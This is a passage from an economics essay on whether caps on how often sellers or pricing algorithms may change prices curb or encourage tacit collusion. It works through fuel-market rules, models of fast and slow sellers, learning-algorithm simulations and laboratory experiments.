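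The rule of one fixed price a day had the opposite effect and cut profits by about 54%. This result fits poorly with the argument that holding prices fixed helps sellers collude. It also suggests that limiting only price increases may do harm where limiting all price changes does not. The size of both effects is uncertain because each rule was tested on only six groups, and the analysis treats each seller's daily profit as a separate observation even though the sellers in a group were reacting to each other.

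Hesch, with Siegfried Berninghaus and Andreas Hildenbrand, used a much simpler game without buyers. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose a price from 1 to 4. If both chose 4, each earned 28 points, and if both chose 1, each earned 14. If one chose 4 and the other undercut with 3, the player who undercut earned 30 and the other earned 15. In the regulated version, participants could lower their price in any round but raise it only in round 5 and every 15 rounds after that.

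The result depended on whether the players knew when the game would end. When they didn't, the average price was 3.64 with the rule and 3.22 without it. Both players chose the top price in 79% of rounds with the rule and in 66% without. When they knew the game would stop after round 30, the rule lowered the average price from 3.61 to 3.04.

This is probably because a price war under the rule cannot end before the next reset, when players can raise prices again. When the game has no known end, that makes players reluctant to start a price war, and prices in the regulated groups tended to hold up until shortly before the reset. If trust breaks down anyway, the same restriction keeps prices low. Hesch considers the open-ended game more realistic, since petrol stations don't expect to close on a date that everyone knows. But the statistical tests make the differences look clearer than they are,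 because they compare average prices round by round, and what a pair does in one round depends on the rounds before.

### Whether buyers can discipline the sellers

Defenders of the rule reply that drivers will learn the pattern. If prices are always highest just after noon and lowest just before, drivers can buy in the morning, and stations will have no customers when prices are high. Austrian drivers did respond to the first version of the rule, which took effect in 2009 and allowed increases only at midnight or when a station opened. In an online survey by the Austrian motoring club ÖAMTC a month later, which Hesch cites, 60% of respondents said they had changed their buying habits, and 21% said they had switched from daytime to the evening. People who answer a motoring club's survey probably pay more attention to fuel prices than most drivers.

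Drivers can also exploit a fixed price pattern more easily than an irregular one. Under the Austrian rule, they only need to know what time of day to buy. Obradovits mentions a study of Toronto, where few drivers timed their purchases even though they could have saved a good deal, perhaps because they would have had to check prices constantly.

But in Obradovits's model, drivers who wait cause the problem. They pay less, but their absence in the afternoon weakens competition for everyone else. Only drivers who compare stations at the same moment put pressure on prices, and the model keeps their number fixed, while the lawmakers were counting on it to grow.

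In the numerical example, if the share of shoppers rose from 10% to 11%, drivers would gain 1% of the fuel's value to them, which is more than the 0.7% they lose by waiting. Obradovits expects the share to fall instead, because the rule tends to bring the stations' prices closer together, leaving drivers less to gain from comparing them. The laboratory tests cannot settle whether the share would rise or fall, because their buyers were either computer programs or a table of payoffs and could not learn to shop around.

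## The case that information and unequal speed matter more than frequency

The models and laboratory tests behind the fuel debate mostly give every seller the same speed. But one online shop may change its prices every hour while a rival changes them once a week. Some economists trace high prices to that gap in speed, and others to what each seller's software can see of its rivals. On this view, a cap on how often agents act helps only if it changes the gap or what the software can see.

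### Five retailers at three speeds

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded the hourly prices of seven brands of allergy drug at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. The retailers were Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens, which they label A to E without saying which is which. A and B changed prices at all hours, C only in the early morning, and D and E almost always just after midnight on Sunday.

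The fast retailers' software appears to track the slow retailers' prices. When D changed the price of a product, A made about 0.8 more price changes for that product over the next three days than its average of 5.7. B made 0.3 more than its average of 0.9. Neither became more active before D's change, which suggests they were reacting to D and not to some event that affected everyone. But the test counts price changes of any kind, so it doesn't show that A and B were undercutting D.

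Faster retailers also charged lower prices. For identical products at the same moment, B charged 6.6% more than A, C 9.6% more, D 28% more and E 33% more. Five retailers are a small sample, and they differ in more than speed. Brown and MacKay compared packs of different sizes and concluded that shipping and distribution costs were not the main cause of the price gaps. D and E may also have customers who care less about price.

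### Why the slow seller charges more

A small example shows how a speed gap can raise prices. Two sellers of the same kind of pill have no costs, and each one's sales are

1 − own price + 0.5 × rival's price,

with prices in euros and sales in thousands of packs a day. A seller that raises its price by 1 cent loses 10 sales, and its rival gains 5.

If both sellers set their prices at the same moment and hold them for the same time, neither can influence the price the other is about to post. A seller whose rival charges r earns most by charging 0.5 + 0.25r. Both sellers do this only when each charges €0.667, which earns each of them €444 a day.

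Now let one seller change its price at any moment, while the other sets a price for the whole week. The fast seller always charges 0.5 + 0.25 times the slow seller's price plus nothing else, so if the slow seller goes up by 4 cents, the fast one follows by 1 cent. That makes a price increase less costly for the slow seller. Its daily profit, in thousands of euros, becomes

p × (1.25 − 0.875p),

where p is its own price. The best choice is €0.714, to which the fast seller responds with €0.679. The slow seller earns €446 and the fast one €460, so both gain and buyers pay for it.

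The slow seller has no reason to cut its price, because the fast seller would respond with a cut of its own. A cut to €0.670 would raise the slow seller's profit to €448 if the fast seller had to stay at €0.679, but after the fast seller's response, the slow seller would earn €445.

This differs from tacit collusion because neither seller gives up profit today for profit later, and neither threatens a price war. The size of the effect depends on how readily customers switch. In Brown and MacKay's example, every sale one seller loses by raising its price goes to the other. Both sellers charge 1 when they set prices at the same time, but when one can always respond to the other's price, the slow seller charges 1.5 and the fast one 1.25.

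Brown and MacKay also fitted a fuller version of the model to the allergy-drug market. They estimate that the retailers' prices were 5% higher on average than if all five had set them simultaneously, and that profits were 10% higher. These figures estimate the size of the effect, assuming the model is right. The retailers took up to two or three days to react. If a weekly price goes unanswered for three days out of seven, the slow seller in the example charges €0.693, so its price rises by just over half of the full increase.

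### What an equal cap would change

If both sellers could change their prices only at midnight on Sunday, the speed gap would disappear and both would go back to €0.667. The slow seller could no longer count on its rival to follow a price increase before its own next move. This is a better argument for a frequency limit than most that lawmakers gave for the fuel rules, but the benefit comes from making the sellers equally fast, and in this model it is the same whether they move once an hour or once a week.

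The cap therefore has to be tight enough to slow the fast seller to the pace of the slow one. A cap of one change a day would not affect a seller that changes its prices weekly. It would slow a rival that changes them hourly, but that rival could still respond on six days out of seven. The slow seller's price would fall only from €0.714 to €0.707.

The slow seller would not want to catch up either, since it earns €446 when it is slower and €444 when speeds are equal. In Brown and MacKay's example, a seller that is as fast as its rival would give up as much as 8% of its profit to become the slower one. A regulator that wants equal speeds may have to tell sellers when to set their prices, because a limit on the number of price changes would still let them stay slow.

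### Programs that follow a fixed formula

Equal speed is not enough to prevent a harmful equilibrium if each seller's program sets its price with a formula that depends on the rival's price and stays in place for weeks. Suppose both programs charge €0.40 plus half the rival's price. Both prices end up at €0.80, and each seller earns €480 a day. If one seller replaced its formula with a lower fixed price, the rival's price would fall by half as much, and the seller that switched would earn less. No other price would earn it more than €480, so this is an equilibrium.

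Neither formula looks collusive, since the programs don't punish anyone and have no memory of past prices. They hold prices up because each seller knows that the other's program will partly match any price change, up or down.

A rate limit on price changes would only delay this outcome. If both sellers start at €0.667 and may update once a day, they charge €0.733 after one update, €0.767 after two and €0.796 after five. To prevent it, the limit would have to make price changes about as rare as changes to the formula, because a seller that can rewrite its formula every time it changes its price is not committed to that formula.

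The same method can support many other pairs of prices, including some below the competitive level, so the model doesn't predict €0.80 in particular. Brown and MacKay expect high prices because low ones require formulas that move a seller's price in the opposite direction to its rival's. In their simulations, sellers who adjusted their formulas by trial and error also tended to end up with higher prices. The firmest result is that sellers do not end up at the competitive prices if any seller's program responds to a rival's price.

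Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, reach a stronger conclusion. In their simplest model, two sellers each use a program that chooses a high or low price based on the other seller's price. The programs respond almost instantly, but the sellers can revise them only occasionally.

Suppose seller A's program always charges the low price. Seller B could do the same, but it does better with a program that copies A's price. B earns the same for now, because copying A also means charging the low price. When A next revises its program, it can expect B's program to match any price, high or low, at once. A therefore switches to a program that starts at the high price and then copies B, and both sellers stay at the high price.

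Lamba and Zhuk prove that the high price is the only lasting outcome under two standard ways of modelling profits. When the sellers can choose among more than two prices, both still earn more than they would under competition, and at least one eventually earns close to or more than its share of the monopoly profit.

These results hold only if sellers choose their programs by looking at the current programs alone. Lamba and Zhuk find that both high prices and conflict can last if sellers may also take past behaviour into account. The results also rest on the assumption that programs respond far faster than sellers revise them. A limit of one price change an hour would hardly affect that assumption if sellers revise their programs once a month.

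Field evidence from German petrol stations fits the formula explanation better than the speed-gap explanation. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, whom Lamba and Zhuk quote, found that margins in two-station markets rose only if both stations adopted pricing software. The 28% increase that Bichler and colleagues cite comes from those markets. If a speed gap alone raised prices, margins should also have risen when only one station adopted the software. Brown and MacKay acknowledge that the observed pattern points to collusion or to two programs that both follow formulas.

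That doesn't refute the speed-gap model for other markets. German stations without the software may already have responded to rivals within hours, so a single adopter may not have become much faster than its neighbour. The research also predates the noon rule, so it cannot show whether limiting price increases would have kept margins down.

### Learning programs that update at different times

Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, study how programs might learn to keep prices high. They simulated two sellers whose pricing programs use Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning. Each program estimates the value of every price it could charge. At each update, it moves the estimate for its last price a tenth of the way towards a new estimate, which combines the average profit since its last update with the profit it now expects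 in future. It then usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random.

The two programs update at random times. When one updates, the other joins it with probability q, which measures their synchrony. At q = 0 they run on separate clocks, and at q = 1 they always update together. In earlier simulations, programs either moved at the same time or took turns.

To measure the outcome, Conjeaud and colleagues use a collusion index:

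(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The score is 0 at competitive prices and 1 when both sellers charge the monopoly price. In the pill example, the monopoly price is €1 and earns each seller €500, so the formulas that lead to a price of €0.80 would score 0.64.

Synchrony raised the index, but how much it mattered depended on what the programs could see:

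| What each program sees of its rival | Both always update together | Each updates at its own times |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Prices above the competitive level, if random experiments are rare | Close to competitive |
| The rival's average price since its own last update | High prices, and price cuts trigger punishment | Profits barely above those from random pricing, and hardly any punishment |
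| The rival's current price | High prices, and price cuts trigger punishment | High prices, and price cuts still trigger punishment |

For the programs that saw nothing, any index below 0.043 counts as competitive, because sellers limited to 20 prices can produce an index that high even when they behave competitively.

A version with only a high and a low price shows how such programs can keep prices up. While both charge the low price, profits are poor and both lower their estimates of its value. If they update together, each program's estimate for the low price falls below its estimate for the high price at about the same time, so both switch to the high price, earn more and stay there for a while. If they update separately, one switches alone, loses customers to the other and goes back to the low price.

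Conjeaud and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the timing midway through a run. For 100,000 updates, the two programs always moved at the same time and alternated between phases of high and low prices. After the switch to separate clocks, they failed to return to the high price together and charged the low one most of the time.

Programs that could see their rival's current price didn't need to move together. When Conjeaud and colleagues forced one to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both prices later rose again. This happened at every level of synchrony. An average is less informative, because a rival's brief price cut may barely change it.

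Frequency plays almost no part in these results. Each program made about a million updates whatever the value of q. The programs also discount future profits per update, so one that moves weekly discounts profits from its next move by the same amount as one that moves hourly. Real sellers discount by calendar time, so frequency affects them in a way that this simulation leaves out.

The simulation is also limited to two sellers and, when the programs could observe something about the rival, to ten training runs for each value of q. Bichler and colleagues point out that there is little evidence that firms often use Q-learning to set prices. They also cite simulations in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude.

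### Common and staggered update times

An equal cap can let all sellers change prices at the same moment or give each its own slot. Simultaneous changes lead to competitive prices in Brown and MacKay's model because nobody can respond before the next round, but in the simulations they make it easier for programs to learn to keep prices high.

Staggering the sellers' price changes brings back much of the problem the cap was meant to solve. Suppose the two pill sellers may each change their price once a week, half a week apart. Each has to hold its price while the other responds, so each has the slow seller's reason to charge more. If they look only at each other's current price and care about next week almost as much as this one, both charge about €0.697 in equilibrium, almost the same as the €0.696 average under unequal speeds.

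Uneven slots would also be unfair. If one seller can change its price only on Mondays and the other only on Tuesdays, the Tuesday seller can undercut its rival after one day and then keep its advantage for six. A fair system would have to space the slots evenly, rotate them or draw them at random. Random slots would also be harder to exploit. Conjeaud and colleagues mention that Repricer, which sells pricing software, advises customers to make their most aggressive moves during rivals' off-hours.

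Staggering is worth the extra 3 cents only if it prevents enough collusion. Full collusion would raise the price in the example from €0.667 to €1, so even a one-in-ten chance of it under a common reset time would cost buyers about as much as staggering. But the simulations suggest that staggering does little to reduce that chance when programs can see current prices. Bichler and colleagues also cite work by Timo Klein in which two learning programs took turns setting prices and still reached high ones.

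In petrol markets, where every station can read its neighbour's sign, staggered slots would therefore probably raise prices slightly and do little to prevent collusion. They make more sense on a marketplace that controls what sellers' software can see. Conjeaud and colleagues note that Amazon's sellers send their price changes through the platform's interface, so Amazon could decide how often the changes coincide.

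### Limits on timing and limits on data

Competition law in the United States forbids agreements to raise prices, but the pill sellers have not agreed to anything. MacKay and Weinstein, in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, therefore propose new regulation. One option is to make all sellers in a market set their prices at the same time, once a day or once a week. The other is to ban pricing programs from using rivals' prices.

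Fixed times could keep sellers from responding to sudden changes in cost or demand, but MacKay and Weinstein reply that many changes are predictable. A ride-hailing company could publish a timetable each day with a different fare for every half-hour, as long as the fares did not depend on what its rivals charged in the meantime. They suspect that buyers would usually gain more from stronger competition than they would lose from slower adjustment.

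They add that with long gaps between price changes, sellers would need large, abrupt punishments to hold prices up, and regulators could spot those more easily than a formula that follows the market partway. This argument is less convincing for a daily limit, since the formulas in the pill example need only a few updates to reach €0.80.

MacKay and Weinstein cite the fuel rules in Austria and Western Australia as evidence that regulators can enforce such limits. But the Austrian rule doesn't restrict price cuts, so some stations can still cut prices faster than others. Western Australia's hold rule is much closer to their proposal.

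A ban on using rivals' prices would still let sellers change their own prices at any time. A speed advantage would matter much less, because the fast seller's program could not respond to the slow seller's price. But regulators would have to inspect the programs, and sellers would have a strong incentive to cheat. Some sellers might also charge more if they knew less about the market. MacKay and Weinstein lean towards fixed times for price changes as the cheaper and less intrusive remedy, though they think a firm conclusion may require more evidence.

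*Limiting Algorithmic Coordination* (Gal, 2023) raises two deeper objections to restricting data. First, a program that learns by trial and error can detect a rival's price cut from its own falling sales, without seeing the price. To prevent this, regulators might have to stop programs from responding to demand, which would defeat much of the programs' purpose. Second, rivals' prices are useful to a company deciding whether to develop a better product, because it needs to know how much more than its rivals it could charge.

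Limiting how much weight programs give rivals' prices would not solve the problem either. Gal argues that economic theory offers no way to choose the right limit, because the same responses that support high prices also help sellers decide whether to enter a market or invest in it.

Gal also describes a time limit that, unlike an equal cap, applies to only one seller. Once a regulator detects coordinated high prices, it would freeze one seller's price and leave the others free to undercut it. If both pill sellers charged €1 and the regulator froze one seller's price, the other would cut its price to €0.75. The frozen seller's profit would fall from €500 a day to €375. Sellers that feared a freeze would have a reason to charge less beforehand.

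Gal offers this as a thought exercise because it demands a great deal of the regulator. Unequal speed would also limit how far prices fall. A seller that knew the regulator was about to freeze its price would be in the slow seller's position and choose €0.714 instead of the competitive €0.667.

Conjeaud and colleagues would rather restrict information than ban it, and suggest that platforms give sellers' programs averages over time instead of rivals' current prices. But buyers need current prices to compare offers, and a seller's software can read a public web page as easily as a customer can. A platform that withheld live prices from its data feed for sellers would also have to stop programs from copying them off the site.

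The simulations also suggest that restricting data alone may not keep prices competitive. Gal cites earlier experiments in which programs with no memory of past prices learned to price competitively. Yet in the work by Conjeaud and colleagues, programs that saw nothing of their rivals still kept prices above the competitive level when they updated together and rarely experimented. Prices could therefore stay high if a regulator hid rivals' prices but made every program update at noon.

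## Whether slower reactions make collusion harder

If a rate limit delays rivals' responses, a seller that cuts its price keeps the extra customers for longer. Whether that is enough to break up tacit collusion depends on how long the delay is relative to the time the sellers expect to keep competing, and on whether they can see each other's prices. When they can't, slower moves can help them collude.

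### How long the delay would have to be

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day while both charge a high price. A seller that undercuts earns 18 a day until its rival replies. Then a price war starts and both earn 4 a day for good. Let L be the reaction lag and r the effective discount rate, so that a euro received after the lag is worth e^(−rL) euros today. Staying with the high price is worth

10 / r,

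and undercutting is worth

[18 × (1 − e^(−rL)) + 4 × e^(−rL)] / r.

Staying is at least as good if e^(−rL) ≥ 8/14, which means

rL ≤ 0.56.

At an interest rate of 10% a year, with no chance that the relationship ends, collusion survives any reaction lag up to about 5.6 years. Under a 24-hour limit, a seller that undercuts gains an extra 8 once and then loses 6 a day forever, a loss with a present value of about 21,900. Without the limit, undercutting would be slightly less profitable, but the difference is too small to affect a seller's decision.

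The result changes if the relationship ends at an average rate of once a day (r = 1 per day), as it might for two programs that compete only for the length of one job. Collusion then holds only if the lag is at most about 13 hours. With a one-hour lag, undercutting is worth 4.6 and continuing to collude is worth 10. With a 24-hour lag, undercutting is worth 12.9, so the rate limit breaks the collusion.

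If interest is negligible, collusion survives as long as the lag is no more than 56% of the time the sellers expect to go on competing:

| Expected length of the relationship | Longest lag at which collusion survives |
|---|---|
| No end, 10% interest a year | 5.6 years |
| One year | About 7 months |
| One month | About 17 days |
| One day | About 13 hours |
| One hour | About 34 minutes |

A 24-hour limit therefore matters only to sellers who expect to compete for less than about 43 hours.

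Different profit figures change the threshold, but rarely enough for a short rate limit to prevent collusion. The two petrol stations in the earlier example, which split a profit of 100 and earn nothing in a price war, can sustain the high price with rL as high as 0.69. The threshold falls with more sellers, but even a hundred identical stations that discount at 10% a year could sustain the high price with a lag of five weeks.

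The price war doesn't have to last forever either. If a patient seller gains 8 by undercutting for a day, and a price war costs it 6 a day, the war wipes out the gain in 32 hours. If rivals take a week to react, the war has to last a little over nine days, so sellers can make up for a longer delay by punishing for longer.

All this assumes a limit that really delays the reply to a price cut, which a one-sided limit on price increases does not.

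### When sellers can't see each other's prices

The calculation also assumes that a rival notices every price cut. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo criticise textbooks, and the report by Ivaldi and colleagues, for saying that frequent interaction helps collusion regardless of what sellers can observe. Their paper *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion* (2019) starts from theory in which frequent interaction can make collusion harder.

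The profits in this example are still 10, 18 and 4, but the sellers now give discounts in private. Each can judge what the other is doing only from the general market price, which is either normal or low at the end of each day. Because demand varies, the price is low on 20% of days even when neither undercuts the other, and on 40% of days when one does.

To deter cheating, the sellers have to start a price war after some of the low days. Cheating for a day brings in an extra 8 and raises the chance of a low price by 20 percentage points, so price wars must cost each seller an average of at least 40 per low day. But a fifth of days are low even when nobody cheats, so false alarms cost loyal sellers at least 8 a day on average. Collusion earns them only 6 a day more than competition, so it isn't worth it, however patient they are.

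Now suppose a rate limit makes each seller hold its price for two days. The sellers can wait and start a price war only if the market price is low on both days. That happens 4% of the time if both are loyal and 16% of the time if one cheats. Cheating now brings in 16, so the war must cost 133 to deter it. False alarms then cost each seller about 2.7 a day, and collusion earns an average of 7.3 a day instead of the 4 from competition. The sellers typically have 50 days of high prices, then a price war of about 40 days. If they had to hold prices for three days, they could average 8.9 a day.

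Without the limit, the sellers couldn't get this result by deciding to judge each other only every second day. After a normal first day, each would know that no price war could follow, and would cheat on the second. But they could average 6 a day if they could change prices daily but learned both days' market prices only at the end of the second day.

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) first worked out this effect in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. They compare a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which actions stay fixed, and a shorter delay before accumulated information is released. When everyone can see everything, the three changes are equivalent, which is why the calculation above needs only the product rL. When information is noisy, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but shortening the period or the delay can hurt it.

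Their model has two players who either cooperate or cheat, and who respond to public events that arrive at random. Whether cooperation survives when they move very often depends on whether those events are bad news or good news. Bad news, such as a customer mentioning a secret discount, becomes more likely when someone cheats. Players can punish when it arrives, and some cooperation survives however often they move. Good news, such as a large new order, becomes more likely when everyone cooperates. Players who move very often see no good news in most periods, whether or not anyone is cheating. They would have to punish its absence, and they would do so by mistake so often that cooperation collapses.

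### Why very fast sellers may be unable to collude

*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) contains a stronger result. In its model, two firms sell an identical product and choose how much to produce. Neither sees the other's output, but both see the market price, which depends on their total output and on random changes in demand. As the time between moves shrinks towards zero, the most the firms can earn falls to what they would earn by competing.

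Each time the firms can move, they must judge whether the latest price is low enough to suggest cheating. If they move a hundred times as often, the gain from cheating between two moves falls to a hundredth, but the chance of a false alarm falls only to roughly a tenth, because a short stretch of prices is mostly noise. The firms therefore have about ten times as many false alarms a day. As moves become more frequent still, the price wars these alarms trigger eventually wipe out the gains from collusion.

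The firms can't avoid this problem by punishing only the cheater, because the price responds the same way whichever firm overproduces. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that unequal arrangements fail too, even if the firms can pay each other compensation. Suppose the firms take turns as the only producer, and the idle one loses its next turn if the price drops. The active firm then has a reason to overproduce, so that the price falls and it remains the only producer.

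The proof requires three conditions. Information must arrive continuously, without sudden revealing events. Firms must be able to react to it quickly. And it must depend only on total output, so that nobody can tell who cheated. Petrol stations and online shops with public prices don't fit, because rivals can see each other's prices. Sannikov and Skrzypacz have in mind markets such as chemicals, where firms sell partly on an open market and partly through private contracts. Trading programs on an anonymous exchange might also qualify, if they can see prices but not who placed each order.

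Their main historical example is the cartel that fixed the price of lysine, an amino acid. Unlike tacit colluders, its members met and made agreements. At first they set a target price and watched whether the market price matched it. Prices fell, and the European producers blamed the American company ADM, which was overproducing but could reply that "one can point a lot of fingers". The cartel then had a trade association collect each company's output every month, and any company that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The monthly figures avoided both problems, since they arrived in batches and identified the cheater. The history fits the theory, but it can't separate the effect of slower information from that of better information.

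In a numerical example with 10% interest, Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that firms that move 100 times a year can earn at most 1.5% more by colluding than by competing, while perfect collusion would earn them 12.5% more. Profits rise as moves become rarer, until firms move about once a year, and then fall because cheating goes unanswered for too long. In this example, a 24-hour limit would do little to help colluders, since even firms that move every three or four days are too fast to gain much from collusion. But prices in the example are very noisy, and the random part of a day's average price is typically about as large as the monopoly price. Where prices are less noisy, a shorter limit could be enough to help firms collude.

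The firms would also find it hard to slow themselves down unless they chose their speeds openly, in which case both would choose an intermediate speed. If they chose in secret, each would want to be as fast as possible so that it could respond to the latest price, and the collusion would fail. A regulator that limited both firms' speeds would be making a commitment for them that they couldn't make alone.

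A limit on moves can also be redundant. According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, the effect depends on whichever is less frequent, the moves or the data. If firms receive market data once a month, a cap of one move a day changes nothing. A sufficiently accurate independent industry survey, published at fixed intervals, could make collusion possible again even among very fast firms.

### Sellers who take turns

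*A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988) models two sellers of an identical product who can see each other's prices but have to keep their own fixed for a while. They take turns setting a price, and each responds only to the other's current price. If they set prices once and at the same time, competition would push the price down to cost, leaving no profit. When they take turns, profits stay well above zero in every equilibrium in which they respond this way.

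One possible outcome is a price that doesn't move. Each seller expects its rival to match a cut but ignore an increase, so neither has a reason to change its price. Economists call this a kinked demand curve, because a seller would lose many customers by raising its price and gain few by cutting it. The other outcome is a price cycle like those in petrol markets, where sellers undercut each other until almost no margin is left, and then each waits for the other to raise its price first. *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices* (Noel, 2004) uses computation to extend the model to three sellers, differentiated products and limited capacity, and finds cycles in many of these cases too.

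If sellers discount the future only a little from one turn to the next, Maskin and Tirole single out a fixed price at the monopoly level, because it is the only symmetric equilibrium that the sellers would never both want to swap for another. At 10% interest a year, a 24-hour turn reduces the value of future profit by less than 0.03%, so a daily limit leaves sellers well within this case. But the argument assumes that sellers can reach the equilibrium that suits them best, and tacit colluders can't discuss which one to choose.

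The pill sellers with staggered weekly slots charged only about 3 cents more than the competitive price. Sellers of identical products have more to gain or lose from each price change, because a small cut can win the whole market and a rival's matching cut can take it back. Maskin and Tirole also let sellers choose when to change prices, as long as each price stayed in place for a short time, and the sellers ended up alternating. A hold rule that doesn't set the hour for price changes could therefore lead to turn-taking, while a common reset time would prevent it.

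Turn-taking may also make collusion easier to begin, because the second player to move already knows what the first has done. A seller that raises its price still takes a risk, but its rival can follow without having to guess what the first seller will do. Ghidoni and Suetens point out in *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games* that turn-taking doesn't change the conditions under which cooperation can last in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each player gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat.

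### How people behave when they can react faster

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested how reaction speed affects cooperation among students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. A computer paired them anonymously to play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time, then gave each a new partner. Two players who both cooperated each earned points at a rate of 10. A player who cheated a cooperating partner earned 14 or 18, and the partner earned nothing. If both cheated, each earned 4 or 8.

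In one version, the students could switch between cooperating and cheating at any moment and saw their partner's choice almost immediately. In another, the minute had eight equal parts, and they learned their partner's choice only at the end of each part. In a third, only the final choice counted. All three versions had the same length and possible earnings. The table gives the median share of time both players cooperated, after twelve rounds of practice.

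| Points for cheating alone | Points if both cheat | Free to switch at any time | Eight chances | One chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

In further sessions, Friedman and Oprea used payoffs of 10, 18 and 4, as in the calculation at the start of this section, and varied the number of chances from 2 to 60. With two or four chances, the median pair hardly cooperated. Cooperation rose steadily as the chances became more frequent, and with one chance a second it came close to the level among players who could switch freely.

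Most pairs cooperated until the last few seconds. When one player cheated earlier, the other usually responded in well under a second, and most pairs soon went back to cooperating. These results are surprising because the players knew exactly when the game would end. Cheating at the last moment is always profitable, since nobody can punish it. Each player should therefore cheat just before the other does, and by the same logic cooperation should unravel back to the start.

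Friedman and Oprea explain this by assuming that people don't mind missing out on a small gain. A player who keeps cooperating until the partner cheats, or until time runs out, can lose at most

(18 + 4 − 10) × τ = 12τ

compared with the best possible plan, where τ is the reaction lag as a share of the minute. For a player who reacts in about 1% of the minute, that is 0.12 points out of a possible 10. With eight chances it is 1.5 points, and with four it is 3. Adding some assumptions about when players stop cooperating, they predict that the cooperation rate should be

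1 − 4.24τ,

which gives 93% for 60 chances, 47% for eight and zero for four. The observed rates were close to this.

Cooperation declined gradually, and sooner than the discounting calculation predicts. Cooperation could survive a lag of up to 56% of the expected relationship under that calculation, but the students gave up at 25%. This may be partly because they knew when the relationship would end. Even so, the experiment offers little support for using short delays to prevent collusion between long-term competitors. For two petrol stations that expect to compete for five years, 24 hours is about 0.05% of the relationship. If the same linear trend held for them, which nobody has tested, a 24-hour lag would reduce cooperation by about 0.2 percentage points.

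The students also saw every move, whereas the theory of noisy markets assumes that players can't. Bigoni and colleagues tested that theory at Tilburg University. Participants were paired, and each produced 3 or 4 units and saw only a market price with a random component. They had to keep their output fixed for one, two or three periods. The researchers set the parameters so that collusion could last only when output stayed fixed for two periods.

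Without communication, participants chose the lower, collusive output 28% of the time when they could change it every period, 24% when they held it for two periods and 23% for three. These differences were too small to be evidence of an effect. Collusion became much more common when participants could chat before the game. It was then most frequent with the two-period hold, as the theory predicts, but timing made far less difference than the chat. This suggests that noise and timing matter mainly to sellers who have already found a way to coordinate.

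Tam (2023), in *Price Setting Rules and Competition*, tested limits on price changes directly, with Western Australia's hold rule in mind. In the first of three experiments, groups of three sellers colluded more when they could change their prices once per round than when they could change them four times. With four changes, they kept undercutting each other, and high prices fell faster.

In the second experiment, by contrast, collusion was much higher without a rate limit. Pairs of sellers competed in real time for an hour. Some could change their prices whenever they liked, while for others the changes took effect together every 20 seconds. In the third experiment, Tam shortened the interval to 2.5 seconds, and collusion was almost the same as at 20 seconds.

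If longer lags broke up collusion, prices under the 2.5-second interval should have stayed closer to those in the unrestricted market. Tam concludes that the start of each pricing period prompts sellers to reconsider their price, and often to start a price war. It is also possible that collusion broke down because both intervals made sellers move at the same time. Either way, the length of the delay had little effect. That agrees with the discounting calculation, in which 20 seconds out of an hour is far too short to tempt a patient seller to undercut.

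Friedman and Oprea mention ATPCO, a computer system that from the early 1990s let US airlines change fares quickly and monitor their rivals' fares. The US Department of Justice concluded that the system had helped airlines keep prices high, costing consumers up to $2 billion. Because it made fares both quicker to change and easier to monitor, the case doesn't show how much slowing fare changes alone would have lowered prices.

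### The cost to cooperation that people want

The prisoner's dilemma applies both to sellers who keep prices high and to neighbours who share water fairly. In both cases, each side holds back because it expects the other to respond if it doesn't. A blog post on Overcoming Bias draws the opposite lesson from the Santa Cruz experiment than a cartel regulator would. It argues that making people live longer or care more about the future is hard, but making them interact more frequently is often easy and can do as much for cooperation.

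Suppose two programs draw on the same reservoir for a job that lasts a day on average. Each gets a benefit of 10 a day if both hold back, 18 if it overdraws while the other holds back, and 4 once both overdraw. Holding back is the better choice if each can respond within an hour, but overdrawing is better if a rate limit lets them revise their use only once every 24 hours. These are the same numbers as in the sellers example, but here the limit prevents cooperation that benefits everyone.

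Unlike a cap on how often each program may change its use, a cap on the amount it may draw would avoid this problem, because it limits the damage directly and doesn't depend on the programs policing each other. Reid and colleagues suggest quotas of this kind for shared resources.

When information is noisy, slower reactions can also help desirable cooperation. Sannikov and Skrzypacz apply their result to a team whose members see the team's results but not each other's effort. If the members watch the results continuously and can change their effort immediately, none of them works harder than they would out of self-interest alone. Reviewing the results once a month could make more effort possible, for the same reason that monthly figures helped the lysine cartel.

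### What to measure before setting a limit

A regulator would first need to know how long the sellers expect to go on competing, which it could estimate roughly from records of when sellers enter a market, leave it or change hands. If 5% of stations close each year and the owners discount at 10%, the effective discount rate is 15% and collusion could survive a lag of up to 3.7 years. For pricing programs, the regulator would also need to know whether they discount the future by calendar time or per update. The programs that Conjeaud and colleagues simulated discount per update.

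The regulator would also need to know how reliably sellers can detect a price cut. It could compare how often a warning sign, such as a low market price, appears after a secret discount with how often it appears when nobody has given one. Investigators could get these data from past invoices, or a cooperating seller could offer discounts on randomly chosen days.

In the two-seller example with noisy prices, the sign was twice as common after cheating as without it, a ratio of 2. With the profits in that example, patient sellers who can change prices daily can collude only if the ratio is above about 2.3. If they have to hold their prices for two days, a ratio of about 1.5 is enough. Between those two values, the rate limit would create an opportunity for collusion. If the ratio is very high, as it is for petrol stations, false alarms hardly matter, and whether sellers can collude depends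 on the length of their relationship.

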